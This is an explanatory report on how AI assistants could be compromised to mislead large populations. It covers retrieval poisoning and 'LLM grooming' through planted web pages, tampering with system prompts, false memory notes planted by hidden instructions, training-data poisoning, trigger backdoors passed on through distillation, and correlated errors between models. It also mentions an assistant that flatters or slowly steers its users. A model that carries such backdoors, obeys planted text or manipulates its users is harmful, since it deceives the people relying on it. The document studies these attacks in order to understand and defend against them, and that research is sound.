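# Poisoning the shared information environment through compromised AI assistants

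## What the risk is and how AI assistants form their answers

AI assistants are products that answer questions in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. A few companies make the assistants that most people use, so anyone who corrupted several of them at once could change what very large numbers of people believe about a subject. An informal name for this risk is "hacking the truth". Compromise means any deliberate change to an assistant, its data or its sources that makes it serve someone else's aims without its users knowing.

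Suppose a government has seized a small border region and wants the rest of the world to believe that the inhabitants voted to join it, though no vote took place. Its agents publish several hundred web pages in a dozen languages, with an invented turnout figure and interviews with invented election observers. Few reliable pages about the region exist, so an assistant that searches the web for it finds mostly the invented ones. A student in Brazil, a journalist in Kenya and a parliamentary aide in Canada each ask a different assistant about the vote. All three get the false turnout figure, with links to the invented pages. Checking one assistant against another would only seem to confirm the story. The journalist prints the figure, and assistants later find the newspaper article too.

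The imagined region is a data void, a subject with so few reliable pages that whatever somebody publishes about it dominates the answers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, notes that data voids often appear during breaking news and that malicious actors can easily exploit them.

### How many people use assistants, and for what

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 29, 2026. It had 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on October 28 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. One count is weekly and the other monthly, and they must include many of the same people, so adding them up means little.

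Far fewer people go to an assistant for news. About 8 percent use generative AI for news at least once a week, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), as summarized in *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), an article in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO. The pollster YouGov surveyed 18,921 people in nine countries for the report in August and September 2026. In the United States the share is 12 percent, which is comparable to the online reach of CNN or the New York Times. In the six countries with earlier data, news use rose from 3 percent in 2024 to 6 percent and then 9 percent.

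News is probably the smaller part of the exposure. A false claim about a medicine, a company or a past war need not be news. Santamato (2026), in *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo*, reported for the news agency ANSA that the share of people in the same six countries who use generative AI to find information of any kind rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 38 percent in 2026. Across the nine countries, 57 percent of respondents had come across AI in a search engine during the previous week, many of them presumably without looking for it.

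How much users trust the answers is less clear. In the nine-country survey, 72 percent of people who use AI for news trusted the answers they received. The institute's other large survey, the Digital News Report 2026, found that 44 percent of chatbot users trust AI-generated news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026). The two surveys covered different countries, and people may well trust the answers they have seen more than AI news in general. The same article reports that only 4 percent of respondents often or always click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 percent for search engines. Those percentages include respondents who never use chatbots, so they exaggerate how rarely chatbot users check sources.

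### The stages of an answer

The core of an assistant is a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It produces an answer by repeating this step. The answer depends on the weights and on the text the model is processing at that moment, and an attacker can tamper with either.

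In pretraining, the first stage of training, an AI company collects an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts that text well. Claims that recur across many documents tend to affect the weights. Anyone who can publish on the web can therefore try to influence a future model, and so can the people who compile the datasets and the company's own engineers. Training data poisoning means placing material in this text so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An outsider's material has no effect until a company trains a new model on it, and the company may filter it out first. If the material gets through, its influence stays in the weights until the company retrains or replaces the model.

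Later training, called post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. People write examples of good answers, people or other AI systems rate competing answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it favours the preferred ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), recent gains in ability come increasingly from techniques applied during and after this stage. The people best placed to interfere are engineers, hired raters, suppliers of examples, and the owners who decide which answers count as good. Outsiders have less opportunity, but they can submit misleading ratings if the company uses its users' ratings in training.

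Everything after that affects the model's answers through the text it reads, without changing its weights. Before every conversation, the model reads the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator. An employee with access, or an intruder with that employee's password, can rewrite it in minutes, and the new version can reach every user of the product almost at once. Firms that build products on another company's model usually write their own system prompts, which affect only their own products.

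The next step is retrieval, in which the assistant's software searches the web or a database, picks some of the results and gives their text to the model to use in its answer. Assistants rely on retrieval most for recent or obscure subjects, about which the model's weights hold little information. Almost anyone can influence this step by publishing a page, editing an entry in an open encyclopedia or buying an old website with a good reputation. The search company can also change which results rank first. Retrieval poisoning is publishing or editing pages so that assistants find them and repeat their claims. It doesn't require a new model or access to the AI company.

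Some assistants also keep a memory of past chats, in the form of notes about the user that the software loads into later conversations. Hidden instructions in a web page or document can lead the assistant to save a false note, and anyone with access to the user's account can write one directly. Each false note usually affects only one user, but it can influence many later answers.

Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer argue in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security, that integrity can fail at the levels of training, model, execution and output, and that each level compounds the problems of earlier ones. For instance, a model that learned a false claim in training may be more likely to accept a web page that repeats it.

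### Who could interfere, and what counts as compromise

Outside attackers, who have no authorised access, range from marketing firms promoting a product to state propaganda services. Their most obvious route is the open web, though some may also try to break into a company's systems. One method that suits them is large language model (LLM) grooming, which means flooding the web with propaganda intended more for AI systems to absorb or retrieve than for people to read. In *LLM Grooming*, Danet (2025) distinguishes this from classical data poisoning, which corrupts datasets that developers have selected themselves. The groomer fills public sources with material that can enter AI systems through either training or retrieval.

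Insiders are employees or contractors who abuse the access their jobs give them. They can alter training examples or a system prompt far more precisely than any outsider, but they leave traces in company records and risk dismissal or prosecution.

Owners and governments are the hardest case to classify. An owner can order a change, and a government can demand one by law or by quiet pressure, so the company's security team has no intruder to find. Such a change is a compromise if the company hides it from users, for example by tilting answers in its owner's favour and presenting them as neutral, but not if the company announces it as an editorial line.

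Most wrong answers involve no attacker. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in fact. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying these errors, attributes them to next-word prediction and forecasts that they will continue as long as models work that way. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC checked assistants' answers to 3,000 news questions in 14 languages and found significant faults in 45 percent, according to The Strategist's *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation*. These errors help an attacker because a planted falsehood looks like another mistake.

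Answers can also drift in one direction without anyone intending it. The law and security publication Lawfare gives three examples. Assistants' citations of the discussion site Reddit fell steeply. The AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia apparently stopped updating in April but still looks authoritative. Google bid in bankruptcy court for Spirit Airlines' data, which could give one unusual private dataset a large influence on a model. None of these is an attack, but an attacker could exploit each of them.

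Using AI to write propaganda also differs from compromising an assistant, because the assistant does what its user asks and the victims are other people, who see the result on social media or a fake news site. In a compromise, the victim is the user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports that researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate got persuasive misinformation out of a language model in 78 of 100 test cases. Propaganda and compromise can overlap, since a propagandist can have one assistant write the pages that later mislead another.

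### What a large attack would need

A wrong answer to one person is easy to bring about. Changing the beliefs of a population takes five things together.

1. Entry. The attacker must get the falsehood into at least one assistant, through its training, its instructions, its memory or the pages it retrieves. Poisoning experiments on models, tests with planted web pages and recorded changes to system prompts bear on how hard this is.

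2. Breadth across systems. The falsehood must reach several assistants, or one that dominates its market. In the nine-country survey 34 percent of people used ChatGPT weekly, 24 percent Gemini, 11 percent Microsoft's Copilot and 7 percent Claude, so two products cover much of the ground. The relevant evidence is how much training text, search results and components the companies share, and how often different models make the same mistakes.

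3. Exposure of users. Enough people must ask the right question and get the corrupted answer. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users asked about the target subject, and one in ten of those got the false version, that would be 120,000 people a week. The first fraction depends on the subject. Audits that put propaganda claims to assistants and count the repetitions help with the second.

4. Change of belief. People must believe the answer and go on believing it. Experiments that measure opinions before and after a conversation with a slanted assistant test this directly. Older research on misinformation gives reasons for doubt. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* concedes that researchers had not established whether online misinformation shapes political beliefs, and that some think its prevalence exaggerated.

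5. Persistence before discovery. The falsehood must survive until it has done its work. This depends on how quickly companies, journalists and users notice, on whether false claims spread into other sources and return to AI systems, and on how well people recover once somebody corrects them.

Because an attack needs all five conditions, even modest doubts about each one make success much less likely. If every condition had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the attack would succeed about 3 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Wide exposure makes discovery more likely, since more people see the false answer and some of them know better. An assistant's owner gets both entry and exposure, but usually only in one company's products, while a propagandist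 who floods the web may reach every assistant but control none of them. A single probability for "the attack" would therefore be misleading.

### How the idea developed

People manipulated search engines long before AI assistants existed. Google used to rank a page higher for a phrase if many other pages used that phrase in their links to it. Pranksters and campaigners exploited this by agreeing to link a chosen phrase to a target page, a practice known as Google bombing. Around the 2004 US presidential election, a search for "miserable failure" led to the White House biography of George W. Bush. By January 2007 Google had changed its ranking method to counter such tricks. Google bombing was a weak way to deceive people because everyone who typed the phrase could see the joke and the other results below it, whereas an assistant usually gives one composed answer in private.

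A chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, published by DeepMind researchers in 2024, describes "weaponised misinformation agents", which are assistants that a malicious actor has taken over and uses to move voters gradually towards a view over many private, personal conversations. According to the chapter, people who encounter a false claim several times become more likely to believe it and harder to correct. Such an operation would be harder to detect than ordinary disinformation, since each user sees different, freshly written text. The chapter presents this as a possibility for future assistants and reports no case. In June 2024, Hendrix (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk*, interviewed the media scholar John Wihbey, who had just published a paper on the risks that AI poses to what people in a democracy can know.

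Security specialists had meanwhile begun to treat the problem as one of epistemic security, the protection of the processes by which a society finds out what is true. The Strategist applies the term to AI assistants, calls them "emerging attack surfaces", and recommends that governments treat them as critical information infrastructure. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) adds the concern that distortions can reinforce themselves, because AI agents write much of the material that other agents then read.

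*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), written by 30 researchers, is the broadest statement of the risk so far. It defines epistemic risks as the ways advances in AI could leave humanity as a whole less able to reach true beliefs, reason soundly and keep its sources of information in good order. It describes three mechanisms of decline. AI can persuade and manipulate people, either through misuse or unintentionally, as when an assistant flatters its user. People can hand over so much thinking to AI that their own abilities weaken, which the paper calls cognitive offloading. Feedback loops between people and AI systems, or among AI systems, can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on. The researchers expect these mechanisms to amplify one another, but they also think AI could greatly improve how people reason, though not by default. A compromised assistant falls most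 directly under manipulation. Offloading would leave its users less able to notice false claims, and feedback loops would spread those claims further.

No known event meets all five conditions. The Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites, comes closest on entry and breadth. Several major chatbots have cited its false stories, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, but nobody has shown that the network changed a population's beliefs through them. The tampering with Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, in May 2025 reached users immediately, but only through one product, and they noticed within a day. The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against crude attacks than against slow and subtle ones, which would take the longest to discover.

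## Why one attack can reach many assistants at once

The tampering with Grok reached only Grok's users. To mislead users of several companies' assistants, an attacker must either corrupt each assistant separately or corrupt something they all depend on. Corrupting a shared dependency usually takes less effort, and competing assistants share many.

### What supposedly separate assistants share

Assistants learn from much of the same text. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies billions of web pages and gives the archive away, and many developers build their training data from it. They filter it in different ways, so a page in the archive doesn't necessarily reach every model. Developers also draw heavily on Wikipedia and Reddit, which hold unusually large amounts of human-written text. According to *Invisible Source Skew*, a Lawfare article by Klonick and DiResta (2026), Reddit has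 licensed its data to both OpenAI and Google, reportedly for $60 million to $70 million each.

Assistants read many of the same pages when they search, because few companies index the whole web and others buy or copy those companies' results. A competitor's product can also become a common source. Klonick and DiResta report an estimate that AI systems had cited xAI's Grokipedia about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. More than 13,000 user corrections to Grokipedia sat in a queue that apparently nobody was checking. A falsehood that got into Grokipedia before it stopped updating could therefore still reach OpenAI's and Google's users months later.

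Some products share the model itself, because many firms adapt a base model that another developer has already pretrained. Outsiders can't always tell when this has happened. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other's base, chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87 percent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting them.

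Models also learn from one another's answers, either because a developer trains one model on another's output or because AI-written text has spread across the web.

### What happened to Reddit in ChatGPT's answers

In August 2026 Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell by 86 percent within a week. The analytics company Promptwatch, whose figures Klonick and DiResta report, found that the share had held steady at 3.83 percent from July 18 to August 7, among the largest of any website. On August 8 ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into several searches, and Reddit's share began to fall. It averaged 0.52 percent from August 14 to 17. OpenAI announced nothing, and nobody outside the company knows for certain what caused the fall.

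An earlier fall in Reddit citations may have started with a change at Google. In September 2025, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations dropped from roughly 10 percent to about 2 percent. Around the same time, Google stopped letting automated tools request 100 search results at once, which left them with the top 10 or 20. Any service that relied on these tools would have lost access to lower-ranked pages. Semrush, another analytics company, doubted that this could explain the whole drop and suggested that OpenAI had also deliberately reduced ChatGPT's reliance on Reddit.

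An insider who controlled such settings could hide the most reliable pages on a subject from everyone who uses the product. The 2026 figures cover only ChatGPT, so they are evidence of how fast a change reaches one product's users. The 2025 drop would be a case of one company's decision altering another company's answers only if the disputed explanation for it is correct.

### Why a shared source defeats cross-checking

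Suppose someone puts a yes-or-no question to five assistants and accepts the majority answer. Each assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, meaning that one assistant's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is wrong only when at least three assistants are wrong together, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

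or about 0.9 percent. Asking five assistants instead of one has cut the risk by more than nine tenths.

Now add a 5 percent chance that somebody has corrupted a source that all five use, and that all five then give the false answer. The majority is wrong with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058,

or about 5.8 percent. Most of that risk comes from the shared source, and consulting more assistants could never bring it below 5 percent. Agreement also becomes much weaker evidence. With independent errors, a unanimous answer would be wrong about once in 59,000 cases. With the shared source, it would be wrong about 8 percent of the time.

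Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of independent sources. If *n* sources have errors with an average correlation of ρ (0 when the errors are unrelated, 1 when they always coincide), together they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent sources. The formula comes from the way averaging reduces random error. Averaging *n* independent sources divides the variance, a measure of the size of the error, by *n*. Correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, which undoes part of the gain. Five sources with ρ = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Even an unlimited number of them would count as only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. In the example of the five assistants, the 5 percent risk of corruption is enough by itself to produce a correlation of about 0.31, so the five count as about 2.2.

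Dependence on one source can do harm even if nobody corrupts it. Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used a mathematical model of two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms hire in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the next name on the same list, so a mistake in that list affects both. If the second firm uses its own evaluator, it gets a fresh judgement. They proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would have done better if both had kept their human evaluators.

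Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that when firms in this hiring model choose their advisers selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) The guarantee assumes that every adviser is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If there is no limit on how far advisers can violate that assumption, there is no limit on the loss. A compromised assistant could violate it on the subject its attacker chose. The model applies to people who consult assistants only by analogy, because they aren't competing for the same candidates.

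### How often models are wrong together

Correlated error is the tendency of different systems to be wrong about the same things because they share data, sources or methods. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 harder questions, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even across different companies and architectures.

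Later researchers have calculated effective numbers of sources for several groups of models, on quite different tasks:

- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.
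- *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which models sorted software by whether it involves cryptography.
- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had models forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known.

| Models | Source | Average error correlation | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
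| 11: six leading models and five small open ones | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 9, from seven model families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 5 | *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| 3: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Spiro | 0.77 | 1.2 (from the formula above) |

Spiro's figure is probably the least comparable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction and some correlation is therefore unavoidable. Even so, human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

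The effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The three leading models in the table's first row were right 93.3 percent of the time when they voted, slightly more than the 11 models in the second row, because each was so accurate on its own. But all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with one another and outvoted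 it.

Some of this agreement may only reflect how hard the questions are. If every model gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, their errors will coincide even if the models share nothing. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from both of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, allowing for each question's difficulty. On the smaller leaderboard, most of the excess agreement vanished, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On the larger one, some excess agreement remained, apparently because some models came from the same developer or model family.

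Their correction can hide real dependence, though, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own failures. When Jo and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's models alone, those models looked unrelated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. Two of the other studies measured difficulty separately. Kohli used disagreement among human annotators and found that it explained at most about a third of the gap between the models' actual accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using the failures of small open models, the correlation among leading models barely changed on their main dataset. Shared difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

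The cause of a shared error hardly matters to someone checking one assistant against another, because the assistants' agreement is misleading either way. It matters more for predicting an attack. None of these researchers planted a falsehood, so their results are evidence that models share weaknesses, but not of how far a planted claim would spread.

Similarity between models is harder to study on questions without a single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They compared the responses by converting them into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and found that average similarity between different models ranged from 71 to 82 percent. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

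Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Two responses with plainly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still typically scored 70 to 72 percent. A smaller effect remained, since pairs in the original study passed 80 percent two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that Jiang's team never measured how varied people's responses would be, and the river is a very old human metaphor. According to Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people on creative tasks, and found that the models' responses were much more alike than people's.

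### How one model can pass a trait to another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small, cheap models that perform almost as well as large ones. A student can pick up false claims from its teacher's answers, but a developer who knows what to look for can filter those out. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a less obvious route, which they named subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, the researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student only on the numbers, and the student sometimes showed the same preference for cats.

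The effect seemed strictly limited to models with the same base. In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between such models, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cloud and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests why. If two models start from the same weights, adjusting the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its weights towards the teacher's in other respects. This need not happen if they start from different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the limit, reporting that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open research model.

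Newer experiments found that preferences can also pass between models with different bases, but less often and more weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students, mostly very small research models. When teacher and student had the same base, 97 percent of students acquired a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and were trained on text in a different order, the figures fell to 19 percent and less than one point. Between two different architectures, they were 14 percent and 2.5 points.

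Transfer between models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. With that method, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from two generations of Qwen. A company distilling its own model has those probabilities, but a competitor that copies answers from a public chatbot usually doesn't.

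The same route that carries harmless preferences for animals can also carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student model with the same base on number sequences that contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. None of these experiments passed on a false belief about the world, so the threat to public knowledge remains an extrapolation. The threat is most plausible among models from one company, or among products that different firms have built on one open model.

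### Why the same falsehood does not fool every assistant

Assistants that share a source can still give different answers because their makers filter training text differently, use different search tools and train models to be more or less cautious about doubtful claims. Audits that test several assistants on the same propaganda often get different answers. If the corrupted source misled only two of the five assistants in the example, the majority would be wrong about 2.2 percent of the time instead of 5.8 percent.

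How much assistants differ in repeating a false claim seems to depend on whether they can also see the true one. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered questions using only a shared store of notes. When the store held one false claim and nothing that contradicted it, every family of models repeated the claim in 97 to 99 percent of tests. When the store also held the true claim, Qwen gave the false version, alone or together with the true one, in 60 percent of tests, compared with 43 percent for Google's Gemma, 33 percent for Meta's Llama and 16 percent for a family of closed commercial models.

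A store of notes is simpler than the web, and a commercial assistant would often already know something about the subject. Still, the result suggests that using several assistants offers little protection in a data void and considerably more on well-documented subjects. Repetition weakened that protection. When models saw one true claim and one false one, they gave only the false version in 15 percent of tests. That rose to 42 percent when there were three or more false claims. An attacker who can't remove an accurate page may therefore still gain by outnumbering it with false ones.

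## Planting falsehoods in training data

The agents who invented the border region's vote might want assistants to give the false turnout figure even without searching the web. To do that, they have to get the figure into the weights of future models. A crawler must copy the invented pages, the developer's software must extract their text, and the filters must let it through. Training on the text must then change the model enough that the effect survives post-training and shows up in what the model tells users. The agents control only the writing and publishing, and the attempt can fail at any later step.

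### Where a planted page gets lost

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in comments under web articles would be lost before reaching a training dataset. Such comments are a cheap way to put text on websites that the attacker doesn't own. Without posting anything on real sites, the researchers took pages from Common Crawl, replaced genuine comments with their own, and ran the pages through the software that produced Dolma 3, a public training dataset.

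Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 percent had comments. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Rules about length, repetition and the like then passed 28.8 percent of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4 percent of those, and an automatic quality rating passed 47.1 percent of what remained. A comment aimed at a random page would therefore reach the training data with a probability of

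0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13 percent. That is less negligible than it looks, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 random pages. Most of those attempts would fail simply because the page has no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, provided that the sites accepted the posts and the crawler came back for them.

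The filters hardly distinguished planted comments from genuine ones. Advertisements never got through, because a script usually loads them after the page has arrived, and Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude material such as planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims.

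These estimates come from one public set of filters. The large AI companies keep theirs private, and many websites block automated comments in ways that a saved copy of a page doesn't reveal.

### A hidden trigger is easier to plant than a false belief

The most widely cited number in this field, 250 documents, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100.

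The number of poisoned documents needed hardly depended on the size of the model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The largest models in this experiment were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 poisoned documents were still enough. When Souly and colleagues added a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

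Both backdoors cause a malfunction only when the trigger appears. The models didn't come to state any false fact, and a user who never typed the trigger would notice nothing wrong. A false belief would also plausibly take more documents to plant. If a trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the training data, no other page trains the model to continue it differently, whereas a false date for a famous war has to compete with thousands of pages that give the right one. An invented event in a data void may be closer to the trigger, since it would face little competition, but Souly and colleagues didn't test factual claims.

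They also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had found that a similar gibberish backdoor survived it even when poisoned text made up only 0.001 percent of the training data. In a separate experiment, they planted preferences that needed no trigger, such as favouring one product over a rival. The models leaned towards the attacker's choice whoever asked, even after post-training.

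Graf and colleagues repeated this second experiment with text written like web comments, and the results suggest that planted preferences are more fragile. They trained models on claims that, for example, Pfizer's vaccine is better than Moderna's, and measured how often the models preferred the promoted name. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the heaviest poisoning raised that figure from 52.5 to 71.5 percent. Post-training on clean conversations lowered it to 54.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for a model that had never seen the planted claims. The smallest models kept about 40 percent of the effect after post-training, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. If that trend continued, ordinary post-training would remove most of such a bias from a commercial model. But commercial models are much larger than any in the experiment, so this is a long extrapolation.

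### How much false text it takes to change a fact

In a study published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and colleagues replaced a small part of The Pile, another public dataset, with medical misinformation written by AI. NYU Langone, the medical centre where Oermann works, reported that corrupting 0.001 percent of the training data led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm. Clinicians judged the models' passages without knowing which models had written them. The poisoned models still did about as well as clean ones on all five standard medical tests, according to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, so a developer who relied on those tests would have released them.

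This is more worrying than the backdoor result because the attack needed no trigger. But a propagandist wants a model to give one chosen false answer to most people who ask, and these poisoned models just produced harmful medical statements more often.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, took finished Qwen models and trained them further, as a developer might do to bring a model up to date. The new text consisted entirely of statements about 52 facts, written in styles such as news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. Some of the statements were true and the rest gave a plausible wrong answer, for example that the tiger is the fastest animal. When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models gave the planted answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. That rose to 27 to 33 percent of the time when half were false, and to over 55 percent when at least 90 percent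 were false. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent false, but the detailed results don't support that at the lower end.) The models replaced right answers with wrong ones, often quite suddenly after a long period of stability, and didn't become noticeably more hesitant as the false share rose.

Real propaganda usually involves more than one wrong word. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over fires they were alleged to have lit deliberately. After further training on the false posts, a Qwen model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of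 36 after training on unrelated text. Most of the questions put to the model didn't mention arson. Only seven of the 15 false accounts gave the figure 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for the false number would have missed more than half of them. In a follow-up test, the model still learned the false story from posts that gave the correct number but used the phrase "arrests for arson", but not from posts that gave the inflated number with accurate legal wording.

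Researchers count training text in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. The percentages in these experiments look comparable but refer to very different totals:

| Experiment | Poisoned or false share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 0.00016 percent | All tokens in pretraining |
| Oermann's team, according to NYU Langone | 0.001 percent | All training data, on every subject |
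| Graf and colleagues | 0.001 to 0.1 percent | All tokens in pretraining |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfire posts | 1.76 percent | 256,000 tokens of further training |
| Churina and colleagues | 10 to 100 percent | Statements in a small update about 52 facts |

False text that makes up a tiny share of a training dataset can still make up a large share of its text on one subject. The largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiment had 260 billion tokens, and 0.001 percent of that is 2.6 million tokens, or very roughly 20 ordinary books. If the dataset also had 260 million tokens of honest text about a common disease, 2.6 million tokens of false text would be about 1 percent of the total on that disease. For an obscure region with 260,000 tokens of honest text, the same amount of false text would be about 91 percent. The *Layer of Truth* results suggest that this difference matters a great deal,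 but they come from updating small models and can't be applied directly to a model trained from scratch.

### What propaganda has already reached training data

Some propagandists are clearly trying to plant falsehoods in training data. Lautman reports in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* that Bloomberg obtained leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under American, British and European sanctions. The plans included imitations of Wikipedia and other reference sites, built so that AI developers' software would collect them. One operation, aimed at Germany, involved more than 200,000 web pages. The documents are good evidence that the agency intended to influence AI models, but not that it succeeded.

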